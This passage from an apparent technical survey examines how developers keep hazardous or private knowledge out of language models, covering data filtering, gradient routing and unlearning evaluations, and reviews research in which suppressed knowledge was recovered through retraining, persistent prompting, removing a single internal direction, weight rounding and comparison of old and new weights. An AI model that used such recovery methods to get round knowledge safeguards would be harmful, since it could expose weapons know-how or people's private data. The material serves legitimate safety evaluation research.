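### Useful knowledge that nobody listed

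Distillation on unsorted text can preserve some useful knowledge that nobody thought to list. If the teacher can convert between time zones and the training text includes examples, the student can learn to do so too. Developers use the forget set to specify what the teacher should exclude, and the rest passes to the student by default. With passive forgetting, the model loses knowledge by default unless developers choose to keep it, so the hospital's model could lose this ability because nobody remembered that appointments depend on it.

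But the student can learn only what the distillation text elicits from the teacher. Suppose ten documents in a corpus of a million contain an obscure but useful fact. A random sample of 150 documents (0.015 per cent) would have about a 1 in 670 chance of including any of the ten. Losing the fact would hardly change the student's score on a test of average performance.

The fact might survive anyway, because the student starts from shrunken weights instead of random ones. In the Gemma experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.25 and no noise was added, so every weight kept three quarters of its value, including the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge. Shrinking doesn't distinguish an obscure fact about medicine from an obscure fact about weapons. A developer who shrinks the weights less to protect the medical fact also makes the weapons fact more likely to survive.

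## Keeping knowledge out during training when labels are incomplete

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't know can remove the relevant documents from the training data. This avoids the need to shrink the model's weights later and repair the damage, which takes a lot of computation. The recogniser is a separate program that filters text before training starts. The model doesn't need a copy of it, so the strong reading of the argument fails if the filter is good enough. But the filter has to find nearly all the relevant documents among hundreds of millions.

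### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on all the data and others on data without documents about dangerous biology, then tested the models on the WMDP biology questions.

Their full filter has two stages.

1. **Blocklist.** A large language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. A program searches every training document for these terms and sends those with at least two to the next stage. About 92 per cent of documents in the main training data needed no further review.
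2. **Classifier.** A much smaller model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimates the probability that each remaining document concerns the target. The program drops those above a threshold.

The blocklist and the classifier both separate documents to remove from documents to keep, and neither has to be able to answer a question about viruses to do so. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the compute that training used. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and remove every document the blocklist catches. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the main training data and removed 8.42 per cent of the documents.

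The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities. They scored no better than chance on WMDP questions asked without a list of options, and above chance but below the unfiltered model when the options were listed. Multiple-choice scores can be misleading, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent on the original WMDP biology test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

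The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the target subjects. They withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added afterwards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the activations that harmful text produces. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. One would expect this if circuit breaking only blocks access to knowledge, since unrelated text can restore that access but can't teach virology to the filtered models.

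However, 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to obtain good training text, and note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. The filter also produces such a collection, because the documents it rejects are mostly on or close to the subjects it targets. As a precaution, the team didn't release its filtered data.

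A filtered model can also use information that was kept out of its weights if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they had the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

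Filtering seems less suited to removing behaviour than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from another project, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, weren't consistently harder to retrain. They suspect filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

### When the filter misses something

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of the dangerous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are dangerous. In a collection with 1,000 dangerous documents, the classifier would flag 980 of them and about 1,250 harmless ones. The model would then learn from the 20 missed documents as it does from any other document.

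Even twenty documents could matter in a large collection. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a larger training set needs a more accurate filter.

### Reserving part of the network

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, propose keeping the unwanted documents and controlling where in the network the model learns from them. Training normally sends an error signal backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the example:

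$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's error on example $z$, $v$ is an intermediate number the network computes, and each $u$ is a number it computes directly from $v$. If every mask value $\alpha$ is 1, training proceeds as usual. Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 blocks the signal along that connection. The developer chooses masks so that labelled target examples mainly train a reserved group of neurons, then deletes those neurons after training.

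Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of the weights themselves. SGTM divides the training data into three groups.

| Training data | Weights in use | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | all | reserved weights only |
| Labelled as safe | all except the reserved weights | all except the reserved weights |
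| Unlabelled | all | all |

The safe group teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them does less damage.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues claim that deleting the reserved neurons removes more than what the labelled documents taught, which would give gradient routing an advantage over filtering those documents out. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples creates features in the reserved neurons that are useful for the whole subject. These features also respond to unlabelled examples of the same kind and improve the model's predictions on them, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

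For example, suppose a model answers a forbidden question by adding an ordinary weight $r$ and a reserved weight $f$. The right answer is 10, and both weights start at 0. The labelled examples train only $f$, raising it to 8. On an unlabelled example of the same question, the model's answer is then 2 too low. Training splits the correction equally between the two weights, so $r$ becomes 1 and $f$ becomes 9. When the developer deletes $f$, the model answers 1. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled examples and trained an ordinary model on the unlabelled ones, that model would answer 10.

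The order of training matters in this example. If the unlabelled examples had come first, they would have raised both weights to 5, and deleting $f$ would have left an answer of 5.

The reserved part also has to be active when the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with one that has separate modules for target text and other text and runs only one at a time. Unlabelled target text went only through the module for other text, so the target module couldn't learn from it. Deleting the target module made the model worse on target text only when every target example was labelled.

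Absorption therefore still requires recognition. The developer identifies some of the examples, and the partly trained model treats the rest as similar. At least some of the features it uses to do this are in the reserved part, so the developer deletes them along with the knowledge. The rest of the network may still be able to recognise the subject, but absorption doesn't depend on this after training. RMU, by contrast, leaves its trigger in the finished model.

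### Experiments with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues first tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The target stories, 20 per cent of the total, were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 target stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text it routed.

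Labels can also cover only part of a subject. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the internal state. After training, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" were also closely aligned with that number.

They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights by routing 20 words or parts of words, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the model's error by 1.687 on virology text and by 1.939 on general text, so deletion alone wasn't selective. After brief training on general text and then on two virology documents, the error was still 0.182 above its original level on virology and 0.032 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words, the increase on virology was 0.171, so the effect extended beyond those words. But the remaining gap is small, and they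 had retrained the model on only two virology documents.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more directly. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Besides leaving some of the Spanish unlabelled, they computed how much of it the rest of the network had learned:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data}}$$

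When 20 per cent of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million weights.

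Another test also included some English stories mislabelled as Spanish. When the labels missed some of the Spanish text, SGTM generally removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did, but its models were worse at English in most cases.

To see why SGTM tolerates missing labels, Shilov and colleagues turned off the masks in a trained model and measured how strongly new text would change each group of weights. Spanish would change the reserved weights much more than English would, as expected if absorption occurs. But the other weights would change almost as much for Spanish as for English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size. The model had already been trained, with perfect labels, so the measurement doesn't cover the early stages of training, when the reserved weights have learned little and can't yet absorb much.

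### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

The experimenters added the label errors in those tests themselves. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They labelled whole articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, so an article labelled "chemistry" can still contain biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

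The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same error. For example, 95 per cent means the model predicts text on that subject only as well as an ordinary model does after 5 per cent of its training.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
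| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The figures are negative because the filtered models trained on more general articles in the time saved. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did, but it also lost some general knowledge.

When the experimenters retrained each model on biology, the SGTM model and the model trained on strictly filtered data both took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's error. The model trained on weakly filtered data took 325, and an ordinary model treated with RMU took only 50. When the models started with matching general knowledge, the SGTM model's biology error fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

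SGTM succeeded partly because its model did not learn biology well. Even before deletion, the model's biology score was 85 per cent below the ordinary model's by the measure in the table. Looser masks narrowed this gap to 30 per cent, but removal after deletion then fell to 88 per cent, lower than with either filter. A developer who only wants to remove biology may not mind. But the result complicates the absorption explanation, because a reserved part that predicts biology poorly should leave plenty of error for the other weights to learn from.

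### Larger models in 2026

Shilov and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept because their models were much smaller than commercial ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, GRAM, on models with up to 5 billion weights. For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer. A company could then switch on the virology modules for approved researchers and leave them off for everyone else.

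In the test on an 800-million-parameter model, the restricted subjects were virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Labelled virology text always trained the virology module and, half the time, the shared part of the network too. Even so, switching off a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did. When only some of the restricted text had labels, GRAM removed far more of that knowledge than filtering did.

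GRAM matched filtering closely in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed relatively more knowledge from larger models. This makes it more likely that reserved modules will work at commercial scale. But matching a filter isn't evidence that absorption also improves with scale, because absorption matters when the filter misses something. The GRAM study also isn't an independent replication, since Cloud is an author of all three studies.

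*LACUNA* (2026) uses similar masks to place invented or selected personal data in chosen weights of a 7-billion-weight model. This lets experimenters check whether unlearning methods change the right weights.

### What still had to be labelled

Absorption is the best evidence that a developer doesn't have to identify every item to be removed, but each experiment still needed some labels. The virology test used only 20 words as labels and no labelled documents, though the removal was modest. The leakage figures for Spanish come from models trained with labels on at least 60 per cent of the Spanish text. SGTM also needed a quarter of the English text labelled as safe. For Wikipedia, it used every article that the classifier assigned to biology and labelled a tenth of the others as safe.

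Labelling forbidden text as safe could be particularly harmful. The Spanish experiments drew their safe group from text known to be English, so they didn't test this mistake. In the example with two weights, a forbidden question labelled as safe would run with $f$ set to 0, and $r$ would have to learn the whole answer, so deleting $f$ would make no difference. A developer therefore needs a smaller but reliable set of labels for harmless text, as well as labels for part of the target.

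The unlabelled Spanish stories were also much like the labelled ones. A real filter's mistakes would be less random, because it would tend to miss documents with unusual vocabulary or in languages it handles badly. Features learned from the labelled documents might not activate on the missed ones. As with corrective unlearning, incomplete labels are enough only when the labelled documents are representative of those the filter missed.

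The developer also has to choose the subjects before training. Roland and colleagues separated up to 20 categories of children's stories in one model, but a developer can't reserve a module for everyone who might later ask for deletion. If the man who posted on a medical forum makes his request after training, what the model learned from his posts won't be confined to a module the developer can delete.

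### Facts that no single document contains

Filtering and routing both rely on text that someone can recognise as part of the target knowledge. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can learn a fact that none of its training documents states.

In one experiment, researchers gave Paris the name "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the city's distances and directions from other cities. One document might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't just match them to memorised ones. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with 5,045 training examples for each city.

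The experimenters then asked the model which city and country City 50337 was, and what people commonly ate there. The training examples contained no such questions, and the prompts included none of the distances. Across ten separately trained models, GPT-3.5 consistently answered correctly more often than a baseline that checked for lucky guesses. When the experimenters put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a model that hadn't been trained on them, and didn't let it reason step by step, it essentially failed. The trained model had therefore probably worked out the locations during training.

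A filter that removed every document identifying City 50337 as Paris would have found nothing to remove, because each distance only narrows the possibilities. If there are 10,000 candidate cities and each distance fits one in 20 of them, one document leaves 500 candidates, two leave about 25 and three leave about one. A filter that judges documents one at a time could therefore pass all three. A better filter would have to consider documents together and work backwards from the hidden fact, as with the deducible facts in a forget set. Removing a few of the 5,045 examples wouldn't help much, since almost any three of the others would still identify the city.

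The inference was easier in this experiment than it would usually be, because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris and Sydney are and was given thousands of examples about each hidden city. In ordinary training data, clues to a dangerous fact would be rarer and mixed with unrelated text. *Connecting the Dots* also found this kind of inference unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated facts. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the two were compared, so stronger models may be able to infer such facts from fewer clues.

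The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a broad filter can still work. The paper's blocklist removed many documents that weren't dangerous in themselves, probably including some of the scattered clues, and the models couldn't answer the open-ended questions from what remained. Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing could in principle do this while losing less harmless knowledge, by isolating weapons knowledge that a model would otherwise pick up from general biology. This would work only if the part of the model reserved for that knowledge responded to the clues. A document about the distance from Sydney to City 50337 looks like ordinary geography, so a reserved part trained on text about Paris might not respond to it.

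## Testing for knowledge that remains

A developer who has filtered, routed or unlearned some knowledge still has to find out whether the model lacks it. Nobody can tell by inspecting the weights, so evaluators try to make the model produce the knowledge. If they succeed, the model probably held it, provided the test didn't supply the answer and a model without the knowledge couldn't have guessed it. A failed attempt doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because another attempt might succeed.

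### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask the model directly. Suppose a company has tried to remove the man's forum posts from its model, and someone asks the model which illness he has. If it correctly names a rare illness, its weights almost certainly still hold the fact. If it answers wrongly, ordinary users probably won't learn his illness by asking that question, but they might by asking a different one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite an earlier case in which changing the question format recovered supposedly forgotten information about Harry Potter.

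When a model fails to answer a question about a supposedly unlearned fact, evaluators reword the question, translate it or wrap it in a story. If any version gets the right answer, the earlier failure was due to the wording. But nobody can try every wording, so even many failures don't rule out that another version would work. Questions about a single fact also miss other facts that imply it, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that even related facts the model holds with low confidence can make unlearning much less effective.

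An open question tests recall, because the model has to produce the answer. A multiple-choice question tests only recognition, so it can detect weaker traces of knowledge. But it's easier to answer without the knowledge, by guessing or, as with the WMDP questions, by choosing the longest option.

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to turn its preference among the answers into a letter, and unlearning might disrupt only that step. A model could assign a far higher probability to "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948" than to the same sentence with 1949, and still choose letters at random. When the WMDP questions came out in 2024, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which had helped to create them, said in TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* that a sufficiently low score meant that a system was "very likely" safe. This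 assumes that a model which can't choose the right letter lacks the knowledge.

### Six methods under persistent questioning

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, compared benchmark scores with the results of persistent questioning. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on TOFU's 200 invented authors. The team then applied six unlearning methods. Four of them (NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU) change the weights. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the prompt, and ICUL's material includes a wrong answer to the question.

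To test the four methods that change the weights, Gupta and colleagues had a second language model ask the 40 questions about two authors that the tested model was meant to forget. The second model used eight styles of prompt, including role play and appeals to authority, and when a prompt failed, it reworded the prompt and tried again. A third model, the judge, scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

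| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | – |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | – |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

By this measure, unlearning reduced recovery by only 3 to 15 percentage points. Clever prompting does not fully explain the result, because simply asking for the answer succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of the time, which was better than the average across all prompting styles for three of the four methods. The benchmark and the questioning give different results partly because forget quality compares probabilities and does not require the model to write an answer.

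Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for a model that never trained on the two authors, so it's hard to tell how much of the recovery was guesswork. In their main example, the SimNPO model correctly says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. The judge also made mistakes. It gave 0.739 to a reply that said Al-Kuwaiti's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, although in TOFU they are a florist and a game developer. One member of the team checked ten replies and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. If the judge often accepts fluent wrong answers, even a model that never trained on Al-Kuwaiti could have a high recovery rate, and each reworded prompt would give it another chance to produce an answer the judge accepts.

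Some of the recoveries are clearly real. One model named the French literary prize that TOFU gives Al-Kuwaiti, and another reproduced a long sentence about the second author's parents word for word. The four methods also tended to leak on different questions, with a correlation of at most 0.29 between any two. If guessing explained most of the recoveries, the same easy questions should have leaked with all four methods, although judge errors could also weaken the correlation. The unlearned models therefore kept some of the facts, but these figures can't establish that they kept nearly all of them.

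The team also translated the 40 questions into seven other languages and asked them without any special prompting. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 per cent) counted as recoveries. This is weak evidence of forgetting because the test counted words shared with a reference answer, and a correct reply in Arabic shares almost no words with an English reference answer unless one is translated. All the replies also came from unlearned models, so there is no recovery rate from the original model for comparison.

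### Looking inside the model

Evaluators with access to the weights can use a probe, a small classifier that learns to read answers from a model's activations. If it learns from some questions and then gets unrelated ones right, the activations contain the answers, though the model may not use them. A probe's failure is less informative, because a probe can read only what the model computes for a particular prompt, and a fact can remain in the weights without affecting that computation. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on RMU models even though people have extracted knowledge from those models by prompting.

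Another test lets a program adjust the numbers that represent the prompt until the model gives the right answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) judges such tests inadequate. One danger is that the answer may come from the prompt rather than the model, because the program needs the right answer to guide its adjustments and can encode it in the prompt's thousands of adjustable numbers.

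A more convincing test changes the model in a way that couldn't have added the missing knowledge. Developers often compress models by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which rounding to 4 bits, or 16 values, brought back a substantial part of the removed knowledge. Rounding can't teach a model facts, so the weights must still have held them. Rounding may bring them back because unlearning changes many weights only slightly. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.51 to 0.54 and the nearest permitted value is 0.5 in both cases, rounding undoes the change.

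### Comparison with a model that never learned the facts

A model retrained without the forget set provides the control missing from the questioning experiment. Any right answers it gives about that set are guesses or deductions from other knowledge. An unlearned model that does better on the forget set has probably kept some of the knowledge, and one that does worse has been damaged by unlearning. If the two do equally well, evaluators can conclude only that they behave alike on that test. ECO, for example, matched the retrained model on TOFU almost perfectly without changing any weights.

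A relearning test briefly trains the unlearned model and a model that never had the knowledge on the removed material, then compares how fast they learn. If the unlearned model learns faster, some useful information survived, as it did in the formerly bilingual model that quickly relearned Korean. That information might be general, such as grammar or vocabulary, and needn't include any particular fact. Deeb and Roger note that without the second model for comparison, if an unlearned model recovers after, say, 50 steps of training, there is no reliable way to tell whether it had retained the knowledge or learned it again. Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because some methods are designed to make further training difficult.

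A relearning test can also teach the model the facts that the test is supposed to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. If an evaluator trains the company's model on ten of the man's posts and the model then names his illness, it may have learned the illness from those posts. The paper also found that results vary a good deal between tasks, so a method that fails one kind of test may pass another.

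### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others that nobody could work out from them. They start by defining removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete if the unlearned weights would have been the same whichever year was correct, apart from the randomness of training:

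$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the trained weights, $U$ is the unlearning procedure, and $I$ is again mutual information. Suppose a model's only weight is the mean of 2, 4 and a third number $Y$, which is equally likely to be 9 or 12. The weight is then 5 or 6. Correctly deleting $Y$ changes the weight to 3 in both cases, so the new weight contains no information about $Y$. A program that prints 3 but still stores the 5 or 6 keeps the full one bit of information about $Y$.

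Nobody can compute this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment.

1. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of different events in the twentieth century.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They divide the facts at random into a training part, $T$, and a test part, $V$.
4. They retrain the unlearned model on $T$ and ask it about $V$.

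Retraining on $T$ can't teach the model the facts in $V$. But if unlearning hid all the facts in the same way, for example with a trigger like RMU's, reversing the effect for $T$ should also reverse it for $V$.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They measured

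$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}$$

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, counting only settings that lowered accuracy on retained material by 5 per cent or less.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because the test used multiple-choice questions. If the original model scored 70 per cent on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62. But random guessing would score about 25, which counts as a recovery rate of 36 per cent. The unlearned model would have regained about 37 of the 45 points that the original scored above chance, or 81 per cent, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

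Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on randomly generated birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more thorough for facts taught this way than for facts from the original training. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, so a method that does well on TOFU may do worse on knowledge from the original training.

A low recovery rate would be good evidence of removal but not proof, because the test works best when one mechanism hides all the facts. A method that hid each fact in a different way might pass the test with every fact still in the weights.

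### Results for newer methods

Later studies have mostly used other tests, with similar results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites seven papers from 2024 to 2026 for the claim that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning.

In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows programme published a study of 23 openly available models that had undergone unlearning. They used WMDP's 1,987 multiple-choice questions on computer security. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), scores on the standard test had fallen towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

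Even a model with no knowledge of computer security might rank many right answers first because of their length or style, so this result also needs a control. The interventions inside the models are stronger evidence. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, gives figures for two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT. When Shone and Dunlap removed a single direction from the models' internal signals, the right answer ranked first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. Removing one direction can't supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must already have held them.

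The study also found that unlearning methods hide answers in different ways. The methods with the best scores on the standard test worked like backdoors, as Dang and colleagues had argued for RMU. Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times as active on text about computer security and disrupted the rest of the calculation. With gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back hidden answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

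Some attempts at recovery fail. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an experiment that removed the internal direction behind refusals from a model treated with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU. The model did no better on the WMDP biology questions, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Refusal through that direction therefore did not explain the low score, but the knowledge could still have been suppressed in some other way. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from genuine forgetting.

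### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even perfect removal can reveal the deleted item to someone who has kept the old model. In the example of the mean, anyone who has both the old model, 5, and the new one, 3, and knows how many numbers each one covers can calculate

$$5\times 3-3\times 2=9$$

The new model contains no trace of the 9, since its weight would be 3 whatever number had been deleted. The leak comes from comparing the new model with the old one, so a better deletion procedure wouldn't prevent it. The company could prevent it by destroying every copy of the old model, but not once other people have downloaded the weights.

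Rounding protects a record in a large dataset much better than one in a small dataset. If the company publishes both means to four decimal places, each can be off by 0.00005. This hardly affects the calculation with three numbers, but with a million, multiplying by the count turns it into a possible error of about 50 for each mean, so nobody can recover a number between 0 and 10.

In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which attackers reconstructed deleted data by comparing the original and unlearned models. They also cite evidence that the comparison makes it easier to tell whether a retained record was in the training data, which affects people who never asked for deletion.

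A comparison might also reveal only which subject was removed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes its activations in ways that let people identify the subject. They studied fine-tuning in general, but unlearning that trains a model on a small forget set is also narrow fine-tuning and may well leave similar traces.

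### Signs of removal in a single model

Someone who has only the new model may also be able to tell what the developer removed. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues removed one question and its answer from each of 101 copies of Llama-2-7B by combining gradient ascent with training on retained material. For each copy, they then tried to pick out the removed question from five candidates without using its answer. Random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

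They made the changes with adapters, as ELM does, which allowed them to score each candidate question $q$ by

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{\text{size of the gradient in the adapters}}{\text{size of the gradient in the other weights}}$$

If one question gives gradients of 6 and 2 and another gives 1 and 2, their scores are 3 and 0.5, so the first question is more likely to be the one removed. The method identified the right question 99 per cent of the time. In a further test on 30 models, it narrowed 2,878 possible questions to three topics, searched those, and found the right question 90 per cent of the time.

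The attack requires access to the weights. Guesses based only on the models' outputs were right at best about 23 per cent of the time. The attack also works better if the attacker knows which weights are adapters, because guesses based on the overall size of the gradient identified the right question only 35 to 41 per cent of the time. Mou and colleagues trained on each removed pair for 600 rounds, which may leave stronger traces than a lighter procedure would.

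An unlearned model's outputs can still give clues to what was removed. For example, words from the material it was trained to forget can cause mistakes when they appear in harmless questions. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) found in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7 per cent of the test questions, all of which the original model could answer. If such failures cluster around one subject, outsiders may be able to infer what the developer tried to remove.

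Deeb and Roger's definition of removal concerns only the answer, not evidence that a developer removed it. A model's weights might show that someone removed the founding year of the World Health Organization without containing any information about whether it was 1948 or 1949. Such a model would meet their definition but fail the retraining standard, since retraining wouldn't leave those traces.

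The distinction may not be much comfort to the man who posted on the forum. A trace showing that the company removed the answer to "Which illness does he have?" reveals only that there was an answer to remove. But a trace pointing to the question "When did he start treatment for HIV?" reveals his diagnosis, even if the date is gone.

### What the evaluator has to keep

To test whether the model still names the man's illness, an evaluator has to compare its answers with the right one. The company can't make this comparison if it has destroyed every copy of his posts. Deeb and Roger's design requires even more of the removed content, because the evaluator needs some facts for retraining and others for testing.

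So proving that a model no longer holds a particular fact normally requires a copy of the fact somewhere else. The company doesn't have to keep that copy, because the man knows what his illness is and could do the test himself. The company could also store a hash of the answer and compare it with hashes of the model's replies. But a reply with different wording would have a different hash, and a thief could find the answer by hashing guesses until one matched.

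Evaluators who compare an unlearned model with a retrained one still need the deleted content, except in special cases. If training is exactly repeatable, an evaluator can retrain on the retain set and check that all the weights match, without seeing the deleted data. But a company able to retrain this way could release the retrained model instead. Approximate methods don't reproduce the weights exactly, so evaluators have to compare behaviour, and the differences that matter are most likely to appear on questions about the forget set. For example, computing TOFU's forget quality requires both the right answers and several wrong ones.

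An evaluator can also check the deletion procedure instead of the model. If a company retrains from scratch and keeps a trustworthy log, the log can show that the training program never read record 4,217. The evaluator needs only the record's number to check this. A log can't give the same assurance for gradient ascent or RMU, because those procedures can run exactly as intended and still leave the knowledge in place.

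Testing a sample reduces the amount of content the evaluator needs, but it suits broad subjects better than individual facts. Suppose someone draws 50 facts at random from a list of 1,000, and a perfectly reliable test finds none of them in the model. The evaluator can then be 95 per cent confident that the model holds less than about 6 per cent of the list. However, somebody still has to keep the whole list to draw the sample, and a particular fact that had to be removed might be among the 950 that nobody tested.

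For dangerous subjects, evaluators can test related knowledge instead of the dangerous knowledge itself. Experts wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to avoid revealing sensitive information, so that anyone could use them without having instructions for a weapon. But evaluators have to assume that a model that fails these questions would also fail at the dangerous task.

An evaluator can destroy the removed content once a model has passed, which limits the risk of a leak. But a company that no longer has the content can't retest the model with a better method unless the person who asked for deletion is willing to supply the content again. A better method can reveal knowledge that an earlier test missed. Many of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined seemed to have forgotten until someone compared the probabilities of the full answers.

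## Repression, thought suppression and self-knowledge

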